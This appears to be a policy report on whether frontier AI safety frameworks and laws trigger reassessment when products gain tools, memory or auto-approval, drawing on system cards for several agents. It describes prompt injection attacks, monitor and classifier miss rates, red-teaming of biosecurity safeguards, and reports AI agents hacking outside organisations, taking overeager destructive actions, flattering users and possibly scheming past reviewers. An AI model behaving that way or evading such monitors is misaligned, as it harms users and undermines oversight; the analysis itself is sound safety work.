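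The remaining exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. To qualify for the exemption, the newer model must meet three conditions:

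- the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause systemic harm
- it scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk
- it has no known differences, including in affordances and safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially

The benchmark condition is easy to meet after a product change, because the same weights will usually get the same score. The condition on affordances is much harder to meet. If a company connected an old model to the controls of a power grid, the model would score no higher on a lightweight benchmark, but the company could hardly claim that the new version was as safe as the old one.

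This exemption also removes the requirement for independent outside evaluation, but not the duty to update a report whose explanation has been materially undermined.

### Who has signed, and who is checking

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list, although its own framework has the clearest rule on tools and affordances. The AI Act still applies to developers that haven't signed, but they must demonstrate compliance another way. According to Commission guidelines quoted by METR, the Act itself requires continuous risk assessment throughout a model's life, with more thorough work "before key decisions".

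The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers, which include demanding documents, obtaining access to models and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

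The first prominent cases concern incidents during testing rather than product changes. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked into outside organisations. The AI Office found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents because it exempts research, an argument that wouldn't apply to a product on sale to the public. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the information requests also covered "monitoring how models are used", so the AI Office may learn something about products too.

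The procedural rules for fines were still a draft as of October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described the Commission as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The AI Office doesn't appear to have explained publicly how large a change in tools or permissions has to be to count as material.

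### What changes when a company copies the wording

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework closely follows the code's rules on updating reports, but nearly all the differences make it easier to leave a report unchanged. The framework keeps further training as an example of a change in capabilities but omits additional tools. The code gives a material change in a model's integrations as an example of a reason to update, while OpenAI's example is an integration that materially increases risk, so the company has to judge the risk before it starts the assessment. The framework's six-month exemption for unchanged capabilities resembles the lenient reading of "and/or", with a materiality test added.

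The document is a public summary of OpenAI's framework under the code, and the full version may be stricter. As a signatory, OpenAI has to give the AI Office the unredacted text.

OpenAI promises to update reports only for models subject to the AI Act. Google DeepMind sets a similar condition for reassessing later versions but does not limit it to those models. Users outside the EU may still benefit from the EU rule, because a company that sells the same product everywhere would have little reason to assess it for Europe alone. That benefit disappears if a company launches a feature in the United States first and brings it to Europe months later.

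### New models and modified models in the United States

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model" or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The developer can publish the report on the day of the launch (Mayer Brown, 2025), whereas the EU code requires it to complete an assessment before making a deliberate change.

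SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. OpenAI also uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, but the phrase "substantially modified" doesn't appear in it.

The more natural reading of SB 53 is that adding memory to an assistant without changing the model's weights does not require reassessment. The law's trigger is a version of the model, and it has no equivalent of the EU's language on tools, affordances and integrations. One could still argue that a powerful new scaffold substantially modifies a model, as the EU's definition would suggest. The purpose of these laws gives that argument some support. Illinois, for example, defines catastrophic risk to include risk from the "use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and a model's tools and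 permissions affect that risk.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, has almost the same trigger. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises it as requiring reports before a developer deploys "new or substantially modified frontier models". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "substantially harmonized", so New York's RAISE Act presumably gives product changes no special status either.

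Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The audit is required whether or not anyone decides that a model has been substantially modified. The auditor could review a year of product changes, but only by examining more than the models themselves.

State law can also cover product changes indirectly. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a voluntary rule about new tools becomes enforceable once the company includes it in that framework. This gives companies a reason to leave such rules out. OpenAI's clause on "significant new features" is in its Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53, so California may not be able to enforce the clause.

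### The coding assistant in Brussels and Sacramento

Suppose the hypothetical company had signed the EU code and its model was advanced enough to fall under the systemic risk rules. Its month-eight update changes the model's affordances by letting the assistant work unattended and run commands without approval. Whether the change is material depends on the company's original explanation of why the risks were acceptable.

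As under OpenAI's rules, automatic approval doesn't undermine an explanation based only on the original test scores, though memory might. But if the company had listed the end of human approval as a condition that would invalidate its explanation, the update would meet that condition, and the company would have to complete a new assessment before shipping. It could still reuse the original results on running commands.

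The six-month rule may apply even if the company decides that nothing material has changed. If the company skipped the month-six update because the assistant was unchanged, the new features end that exemption on the strict reading, and by then the last report is eight months old. The code doesn't specify whether an updated report is due at once or at month twelve. The company could avoid updating the report if the model was no longer among its most capable, or if it could show that the new version was similarly safe.

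Under SB 53, the company can reasonably say that it has deployed neither a new model nor a substantially modified one, and publish nothing. But if its SB 53 framework contains a rule like Meta's on new affordances, and the update triggered that rule, California could fine the company for ignoring it.

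## Which agent products were assessed under a framework at launch?

OpenAI ran framework tests on Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent, its main agent products of early and mid-2025, and described the tests in each product's system card. All three used a specially trained model, so a policy that covered only new models could have led to the same tests. Less public evidence exists about agents that companies built on models they had already released. Meta assessed one such system under its framework in June 2026. Three months later it announced Muse, a personal agent that can send email and spend money, without mentioning the framework.

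A company that published no assessment of a product may still have assessed it, or may have relied on an earlier assessment of the model.

Launch documents also contain a lot of safety testing that has little to do with frameworks. Much of it concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email in the hope that an agent will obey them. An agent could be easy to trick into leaking its user's bank details and still be far below every capability threshold. Conversely, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, which the company had rated Critical in cybersecurity, resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test.

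### Operator and deep research

Operator carried out tasks in a web browser on a remote computer. OpenAI published the *Operator System Card* on January 23, 2025, with ratings under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated Operator Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. The card covered harmful tasks, mistakes by the model and prompt injection separately from these ratings.

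OpenAI later moved Operator from a version of GPT-4o to a version of o3 and published another system card. It tested the new model on the same harmful agentic tasks as the old one. Refusals of illicit activities rose from 97% to 100%, while unnecessary refusals fell from 30% to 13%. Although this update changed the model and left the product much the same, OpenAI could have run these tests just as easily after a change to the product alone.

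Deep research searches the web and writes long reports. Before releasing it to Pro subscribers, OpenAI ran Preparedness evaluations, governance reviews, and extra tests of the risks that browsing added. It then did more human and automated testing before a wider release. The system card describes both stages as past events, so OpenAI evidently published it after Pro subscribers got access.

### ChatGPT agent and biological weapons

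When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, it became the company's first product rated High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). The agent combined the research ability of OpenAI's deep research tool with Operator's browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive.

In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it treated the launch as High even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for that level. It did so because its previous models had already been close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. OpenAI wrote that "each recent increase in capability may appear minor" in isolation, but that together such increases could take a model past the threshold.

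The agent did no better than earlier models on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It got the highest score on a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but this was still below the median expert score of 42%.

The clearest improvement came from tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Eight of its staff used a version of the agent trained not to refuse requests, through the ChatGPT platform. They found that it outperformed o3 on tasks that benefited from finding and comparing several sources, and performed roughly as well on other tasks. On ten very difficult biology questions that required literature searches, the agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. This suggests that an agent that searches well can be more useful to an attacker even if its other abilities have hardly changed. It is poor evidence that the agent knew more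 biology in general, because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong.

OpenAI had trained a new model to use the tools, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the training. Repeating the questions with o3 itself in the finished product would have been informative.

SecureBio also had trouble with the product changing during the tests. The agent had been working through long chains of searches, reasoning and code, but at one point it began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. It scored lower than o3 on the affected questions. SecureBio attributed the drop to an apparent change in the agent's functionality. This can happen in any test of a live product, and the results apply only to the configuration the company was running at the time.

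Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse requests. They rated its answers to biological questions at about the level of a specialist. The agent did worse when carrying out tasks itself, possibly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches. If so, engineers could have made it more capable later by fixing the software, without further training of the model.

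OpenAI tested cybersecurity differently. It gave the model a Linux computer with standard hacking tools and a scaffold for running commands. It focused on results without web browsing because a model that looks up the solution to a published challenge gets credit for a skill it may not have. This makes sense for measuring the model's own skill, but an attacker using the product could look things up too, so the tests assessed the model better than they assessed the agent people would use. The model performed about as well as o3, and OpenAI placed it below High for cybersecurity.

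### What the High rating changed

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the High rating, which meant the company needed safeguards against biological misuse before launch. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical advice on biological work that could be used for good or harm. It also added two automated monitors. The first picked out anything related to biology and passed it to the second, a reasoning model that judged whether the response was safe to show the user. The monitors covered all the agent's traffic, including calls to outside tools.

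In OpenAI's tests, the first monitor found 96% of the biology-related content. The second caught about 84% of the dangerous or sensitive material in a deliberately difficult set, and roughly a third of the responses it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI accepted the false alarms so that it would miss fewer dangerous conversations.

Outside testers then attacked the product with these protections in place. Sixteen people with relevant doctorates used a pre-release version of the web interface and made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided that its policy allowed the content. The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many dangerous requests in early versions, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses.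 It considered the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use.

OpenAI also tested whether the finished product helped people with no biology background. Participants took one quiz using search engines and another using ChatGPT agent, with questions about producing either anthrax or the poison abrin. On abrin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. The study was only large enough to detect a large effect, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is still possible. Participants used a version with safeguards, so the results don't measure how much the underlying model could have helped.

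*Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence of risk and for publishing such a detailed card. The decision also affected later models. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated the reasoning version as High for biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent".

This is good evidence that OpenAI can assess an agent as a system. It tested people's use of the actual interface, added monitors around the model and checked whether they worked. This is much weaker evidence that OpenAI reviews product changes, because the new model alone would have been enough to start the process.

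### Restrictions for a different reason

OpenAI also launched ChatGPT agent with its memory turned off because it worried that a malicious website could trick the agent into revealing what it remembered about the user, not because of the biological rating. For similar reasons, OpenAI limited what the terminal could download. When the agent was on a sensitive site, such as an email account, it paused if the user stopped watching.

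OpenAI tested these risks separately from those covered by the Preparedness Framework. With a text-based browser, the model ignored 99.5% of irrelevant or malicious instructions in artificial examples. With the visual browser, it resisted 67% of attacks that required it to fetch private information, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI measured the model alone here, without the monitors and confirmation requests that also protected users.

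One of those protections was to ask for approval before actions such as sending an email. The agent asked in 91% of the test cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. It asked every time for financial transactions.

The memory restriction was probably very useful to customers, but it does not count as a response to a framework threshold. OpenAI said it might revisit the restriction after launch. A change could weaken the protection against data theft without affecting the biological evaluations.

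### Meta's assessment of a new scaffold

Meta's framework assessment of Muse Spark Contemplating, released in June 2026, is a clearer example of an assessment prompted largely by changes around a model. The release gave the existing Muse Spark model more time to reason and had several agents work on a problem together. Meta called the result a model but described the additions as reasoning and orchestration at inference time, meaning while the system was answering.

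Meta assessed Muse Spark Contemplating under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). The tests used the same settings as the released version. This matters because the system uses several cooperating agents, and testing a single call to the model would leave out most of what was new.

The changes in capability were small and uneven. Scores rose from 55.7% to 60.9% on a test about dangerous human pathogens and from 87.3% to 93.7% on a test about laboratory protocols. The score on a molecular biology test fell from 54.4% to 52.0%. As with the original Muse Spark, Meta couldn't rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. It judged that the same safeguards still reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

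For Contemplating, Meta did not repeat the hacking tests that require an agent to use tools. Reusing the old results was reasonable for this product because users could reach it only through a chat interface, without the tools needed for that kind of attack. Meta had also tested the original model with such tools and found that it did not reach the high-risk level.

Meta also argued, less convincingly, that even with tools, the new scaffold wouldn't make the model meaningfully better at attacks "for a given token budget", meaning with the same amount of text to read and write. But Contemplating's distinguishing feature was that it used much more computing power, so a comparison at a fixed budget leaves out some of the advantage an attacker would want, especially if the system could explore several approaches at once.

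This gap was less important while Contemplating had no tools. Meta also relied on the limited deployment when it judged the risks of losing control of the system and of AI speeding up AI development. It postponed a full assessment of one category of biological and chemical outcomes until a future deployment triggered the assessment. In this recent case, what Meta needed to test therefore depended on the interface as well as the model.

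### Muse arrives with a shell and a credit card

Muse had many of the affordances that Contemplating lacked. Meta launched it on September 8, 2026, as a personal agent with its own cloud computer. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it could operate a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for the user. It remembered personal details, kept working after the user closed the app, and could buy things through a payment service. It asked the user before taking sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

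The model came out shortly before the agent. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2, and that its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the update would help with personal agents. Meta's announcement of the agent mentioned Muse Spark without a version number, presumably referring to version 1.3.

The announcement had a long section on privacy and security but did not mention the Advanced AI Scaling Framework or give a risk rating for the agent.

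*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains the security design in much more detail. Sheasha, a Meta vice-president, wrote that staff had used Muse since early 2026 and that letting software run unattended with access to their inboxes and a shell "didn't always work out as planned". Meta designed the system assuming that the agent might already be under attack.

Muse runs inside an isolated part of its cloud computer. Another service stores passwords outside that area, so Muse can use them without seeing them. Everything Muse sends to the outside world must pass through a separate program, the Sentinel, which Muse can't override. The Sentinel can also ask the user for permission. If a malicious email causes Muse to try to send a user's tax return to a stranger, the Sentinel may still stop the message.

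Meta tested Muse through extensive use by staff, automated attacks and a private bug bounty, which pays security researchers for reporting flaws. At launch it opened the bounty to everyone. It offered up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affected one user. This product testing addresses dangers that a test of the model alone could miss.

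Some of the protection also concerned the kind of harm that frameworks cover. A separate set of models and classifiers inspected the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model, and Sheasha described them as important for "controlling frontier risk" as well as for detecting prompt injection. But a safeguard can exist without anyone publishing how dangerous the complete system would be if the safeguard failed.

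Under Meta's framework, tools, scaffolds and added affordances can be reasons for a new or updated report, so it would be useful to know what Meta decided about the Muse launch. Sheasha wrote that Muse can launch groups of subagents, write its own connections to other services, build tools and edit itself. A test with a fixed scaffold might not show what Muse can do after several weeks of making tools for itself.

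Meta may have tested Muse Spark 1.3 with an equally powerful scaffold a few days earlier, found that the agent added no material risk, and decided that its framework required no further report. For an earlier version, Muse Spark 1.1, Meta published a framework assessment and, in a separate section, tests of misuse and prompt injection in agentic settings.

However, a reader couldn't assume that Meta's earlier conclusions applied to Muse. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed the original model's deployment within the Meta AI assistant. The Contemplating report's argument relied partly on users having no tools. Muse gave the model a shell, a browser and access to people's accounts, so Meta needed to reassess at least those parts of the argument. The launch announcement doesn't make clear whether it did.

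### OpenAI adds Dots to an existing system card

OpenAI launched a similar product, Dots, three weeks later. *Introducing dots* described Dots as agents that are always on and can work by themselves. According to the Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 26 days before it launched dots. On launch day, OpenAI added an appendix about dots to Astra's system card and described them as "built on existing model and agent capabilities". It also published *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which covers protected workspaces, secure sign-ins, rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts.

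Adding an appendix to the model's card is useful because it keeps the documentation for a product and its model together, and the card's change log records when OpenAI added it. Neither the appendix nor the log entry shows that OpenAI made a new framework determination. However, because Astra was rated Critical and OpenAI monitored the model's tool use, Dots started with stronger protections than an agent built on a lower-rated model would have needed.

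The product still needed a review because those protections also have to work when an agent runs all day with access to thousands of services.

TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) noted that OpenAI launched Dots less than a day after delaying GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A company can consistently hold back one model and build a product on another that has passed its tests. But anyone who followed only model releases would have thought OpenAI was slowing down that week, when it was also letting an existing model do much more.

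The table sets out these launches. The column on framework results records what the companies published and makes no assumption about unpublished reviews.

| Product and date | Model | Published framework result | Evidence about the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Trained to use a computer | Medium for persuasion; Low in the other categories | Harmful tasks, mistakes and prompt injection |
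| Deep research, 2025 | Trained for web research | Preparedness evaluations before the Pro launch | Extra tests of browsing risks |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | New model in the o3 family | High for biology as a precaution; below High for cybersecurity | Tests by experts and novices through the interface; prompt-injection tests |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, June 2026 | Muse Spark with added reasoning and orchestration | Moderate or lower with safeguards | Tests in the released configuration, without user tools |
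| Muse, September 2026 | Muse Spark, presumably version 1.3 | None in the launch announcement | Staff use, automated attacks and a bug bounty |
| Dots, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, released 26 days earlier | Critical for cybersecurity, given to Astra before the launch | An appendix to Astra's card and a separate account of product safeguards |

### Thirty agents in the AI Agent Index

These are unusually well-documented products from two large developers. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index covers a broader set of 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025, before Muse and Dots launched.

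Every agent had to be able to work with little human oversight, plan towards complex goals and make changes in its environment. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* also lists the ability to make at least three autonomous tool calls as a requirement. The product had to be publicly available and usable for a range of tasks, and either the agent or its developer had to be prominent. Twelve of the agents were chat applications, five were browser agents and 13 were products for businesses.

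Seven experts used public documents and correspondence with developers to record 45 pieces of information about each agent, or 1,350 in total. They did not run their own safety tests, so the Index measures disclosure and can't be used to rank the agents by safety.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and 23 had no third-party testing on record. The researchers judged 13 agents to have frontier levels of autonomy, but only four of those had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. By contrast, the researchers found published AI safety frameworks for half of the developers.

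*2025 AI Agent Index*, the paper behind the Index, reports that 135 of the 240 safety-related entries (about 56%) had no public information. Missing information was much rarer across all entries, though sources differ on the total. The Index's website gives 227 empty entries out of 1,350, while the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives 198. Staufer, one of the researchers, told the university that companies publish broad frameworks "that sound reassuring" but little of the evidence needed to understand the risks.

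Even the four system cards may not all contain framework assessments. A card may report how often an agent resists prompt injection without any comparison of the agent's abilities with a capability threshold. Or it may report a framework rating for the model but test results for only a few of the product's features.

The Index includes OpenAI's Codex coding agent and Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. The totals don't show which agents had cards, so they can't show whether any one of these products was assessed under a framework at launch. Anthropic's computer-use feature, Chrome extension and Cowork agent have no entries of their own. The discussion of Claude Code in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concerned use by the company's own staff.

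Counting only agent-specific documents can also make a developer look less careful than it was. Before Dots existed, OpenAI had tested Astra in realistic browsing and office environments and checked for unauthorised transactions, lost data and attempts to get around controls. Those results are relevant to an agent that handles people's email, even though they appear in the model's card. They are less informative about what happens after the agent has run for a month with a particular customer's accounts.

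## What review do memory, background running and looser permissions get when added later?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic made all four kinds of product change to Claude in under six weeks. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, from July 7 Claude could send email through Microsoft 365, and its scheduled tasks could run with no device online. Anthropic released a rebuilt memory on July 10. On August 14, its coding agent stopped asking many users to approve each action by default.

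Companies publish much more about some of these features than others. Anthropic and OpenAI have released detailed tests of the modes that replace user approval. For memory, they have mostly published short statements or tests of how well it works. For connectors and scheduled tasks, they have mainly published instructions for turning them on.

### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, instead of only a list of saved notes. OpenAI announced the change in a short update at the top of an older post, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). The update covered how to turn the feature off and who would get it first, but included no test results or risk assessment. Willison (2025), who writes about AI tools, wrote that the closest thing to an official announcement seemed to be a tweet.

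OpenAI did release the feature in stages. According to Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade*, it went first to Plus and Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area and the UK. Free users got a lighter version in June. In the original 2024 post, OpenAI had also said it was working to reduce biases and to stop ChatGPT from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked.

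OpenAI published more numbers when it rebuilt memory in June 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads past chats and keeps a summary of the user up to date. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and accuracy on questions affected by the passage of time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The announcement contained no safety results. OpenAI measured recall on everyday topics such as camera equipment and dinner plans, but better recall could also help an agent continue a long and dangerous project.

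Anthropic said more about safety when it introduced memory. It released the feature to business customers in September 2025 and promised to keep testing before expanding access (*Bringing memory to teams at work*). Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reported the expansion to individual subscribers in October. By then, according to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*, Anthropic had tested whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or help users get around safeguards. Dataconomy reported that the testing revealed some responses that needed changing. The test of safeguards is relevant to a safety framework because some of those safeguards block help with weapons, but Anthropic gave no figures on how often memory helped users get around them.

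In August 2026, Anthropic extended the same memory to Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes privacy protections, such as never storing government ID numbers, but no tests of how an agent behaves with a memory of months of someone's chats. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* points out that users can't keep memory on in chat while blocking Cowork from using it.

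### Email access and scheduled work

Until July 2026, Claude's Microsoft 365 connector could only search and read. Anthropic then added the ability to send email, change mailbox settings, and edit calendars and files. Its release notes describe two safeguards. An administrator of the customer's Microsoft accounts must consent to the wider permissions, and an administrator must then turn on the new tools. Anthropic reported no tests in those notes. The consent step leaves much of the decision to the customer, who knows which mailboxes are sensitive but has little idea how often Claude sends the wrong message.

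OpenAI released scheduled tasks in ChatGPT as a beta for paying subscribers in January 2025. Dataconomy reported that users chose an option labelled "4o with scheduled tasks", so the feature apparently ran on a model already in use. One example in Fortune (2025) was a daily reminder to practise the guitar.

According to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task can now start when an email or Slack message arrives, act through connected apps, and run up to 30 times an hour. If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. In large organisations, administrators must enable these event-triggered tasks before members can create them. The page describes no tests, but a help page is an unlikely place for them. In nearly two years, the feature has gone from sending reminders to being able to respond to messages from strangers. The models behind it have changed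 too, but much of the new risk comes from what can start a task and what the task can access.

Companies also combine these features. In November 2025, Anthropic gave its Chrome extension scheduled tasks and a mode in which Claude carries out a plan without asking again once the user has approved it. The hypothetical coding assistant's month-eight update combined the same two kinds of change. Anthropic said it was expanding access to the extension "after months of testing", but gave no test results in the release notes.

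### Replacing the user's approval with a classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running a command or modifying a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, software makes most of these decisions.

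Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decisions. A fast first pass tends to block, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

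Anthropic reported that this system's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff and missed 17% (about nine) of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had really attempted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully.

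The first version was a research preview for Team customers, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. Outside researchers soon tested it on harder cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits on what the agent could touch were not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the miss rate was 81% across 128 scenarios, partly because the agent could do damage through file edits that the classifier didn't check.

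Anthropic ran further tests before making auto mode the default for individual and Team plans in August. It described them in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The miss rates it has published are all far below the independent one:

| Dangerous actions tested | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions by an overeager agent | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
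| 1,053 dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic made fixes | 7% |
| Actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios (*Measuring the Permission Gate*) | 81% |

The study of human reviewers matters most for the decision to change the default. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode missed. The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

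The earlier example assumed that users would catch nine of ten destructive commands a day. If users performed like Anthropic's testers, they would catch one or two, while auto mode would catch about nine, so removing the approval request would make the product much safer. But the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose database was at stake.

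Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison leaves out how often each mode led to a flag. In a test by Trajectory Labs, a contractor, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so there was little for auto mode to prevent.

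A later version of Claude Code made auto mode the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic said auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps, and noted that its published data was specific to Claude Code.

OpenAI has a similar mode in Codex, its coding agent, and has also published tests of it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on 10,000 actions inside the company. All but 720 stayed within a sandbox. A reviewing agent approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven, and only three of those refusals ended with a question to the user. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections of three types.

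Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on the reviewer to stop a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intentions. It could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. A framework concerned with misalignment would need evidence about that danger, which a high score on overeager mistakes doesn't provide.

### How a routine launch works

The most detailed public account of OpenAI's ordinary launch process concerns a launch that went wrong. In April 2025, the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This was a model update, because it involved further training. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company listed the checks that a new version went through:

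- automated tests of abilities, personality and general usefulness
- conversations with experienced staff, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks"
- safety tests that can block a launch, mostly concerning harm by malicious users
- a check for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, for "potentially frontier models"
- red-teaming, in which testers attack the model, for frontier models or those "introducing risky new product surfaces"
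- a trial with a small share of users

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial liked the new version. Some staff thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday night it was changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each conversation), and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

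Memory may have played a part. The update included changes meant to make better use of memory, user feedback and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI also found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It had expanded ChatGPT's memory only two weeks before the update. A team that tested the new memory with the old model, or the new model without stored memories, could have missed how the two interacted.

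OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, to add sycophancy tests, and to try some versions with volunteers before launch. It didn't list a separate privacy or security review, although the limits on what ChatGPT remembers suggest that someone at OpenAI considers privacy.

Anthropic's account of a bad month for Claude Code shows how similar checks work when only the product changes. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes:

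- a lower default for how long the model reasons
- a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle
- a prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with the prompt instruction, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20. It now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually.

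Users complained because all three changes made the product worse. Few customers would have reported an update that made Claude Code unexpectedly good at breaking into networks.

### Useful and safe, or capable of catastrophe?

In an ordinary review, a company considers whether people will find a feature useful and whether it might hurt them or others, while under a frontier safety framework it assesses whether the system could now contribute to a catastrophe. On the scale that Anthropic used to grade harm in Claude Code sessions, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Harm that scored 10 could ruin a business and still be far less severe than the existential threats that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addresses.

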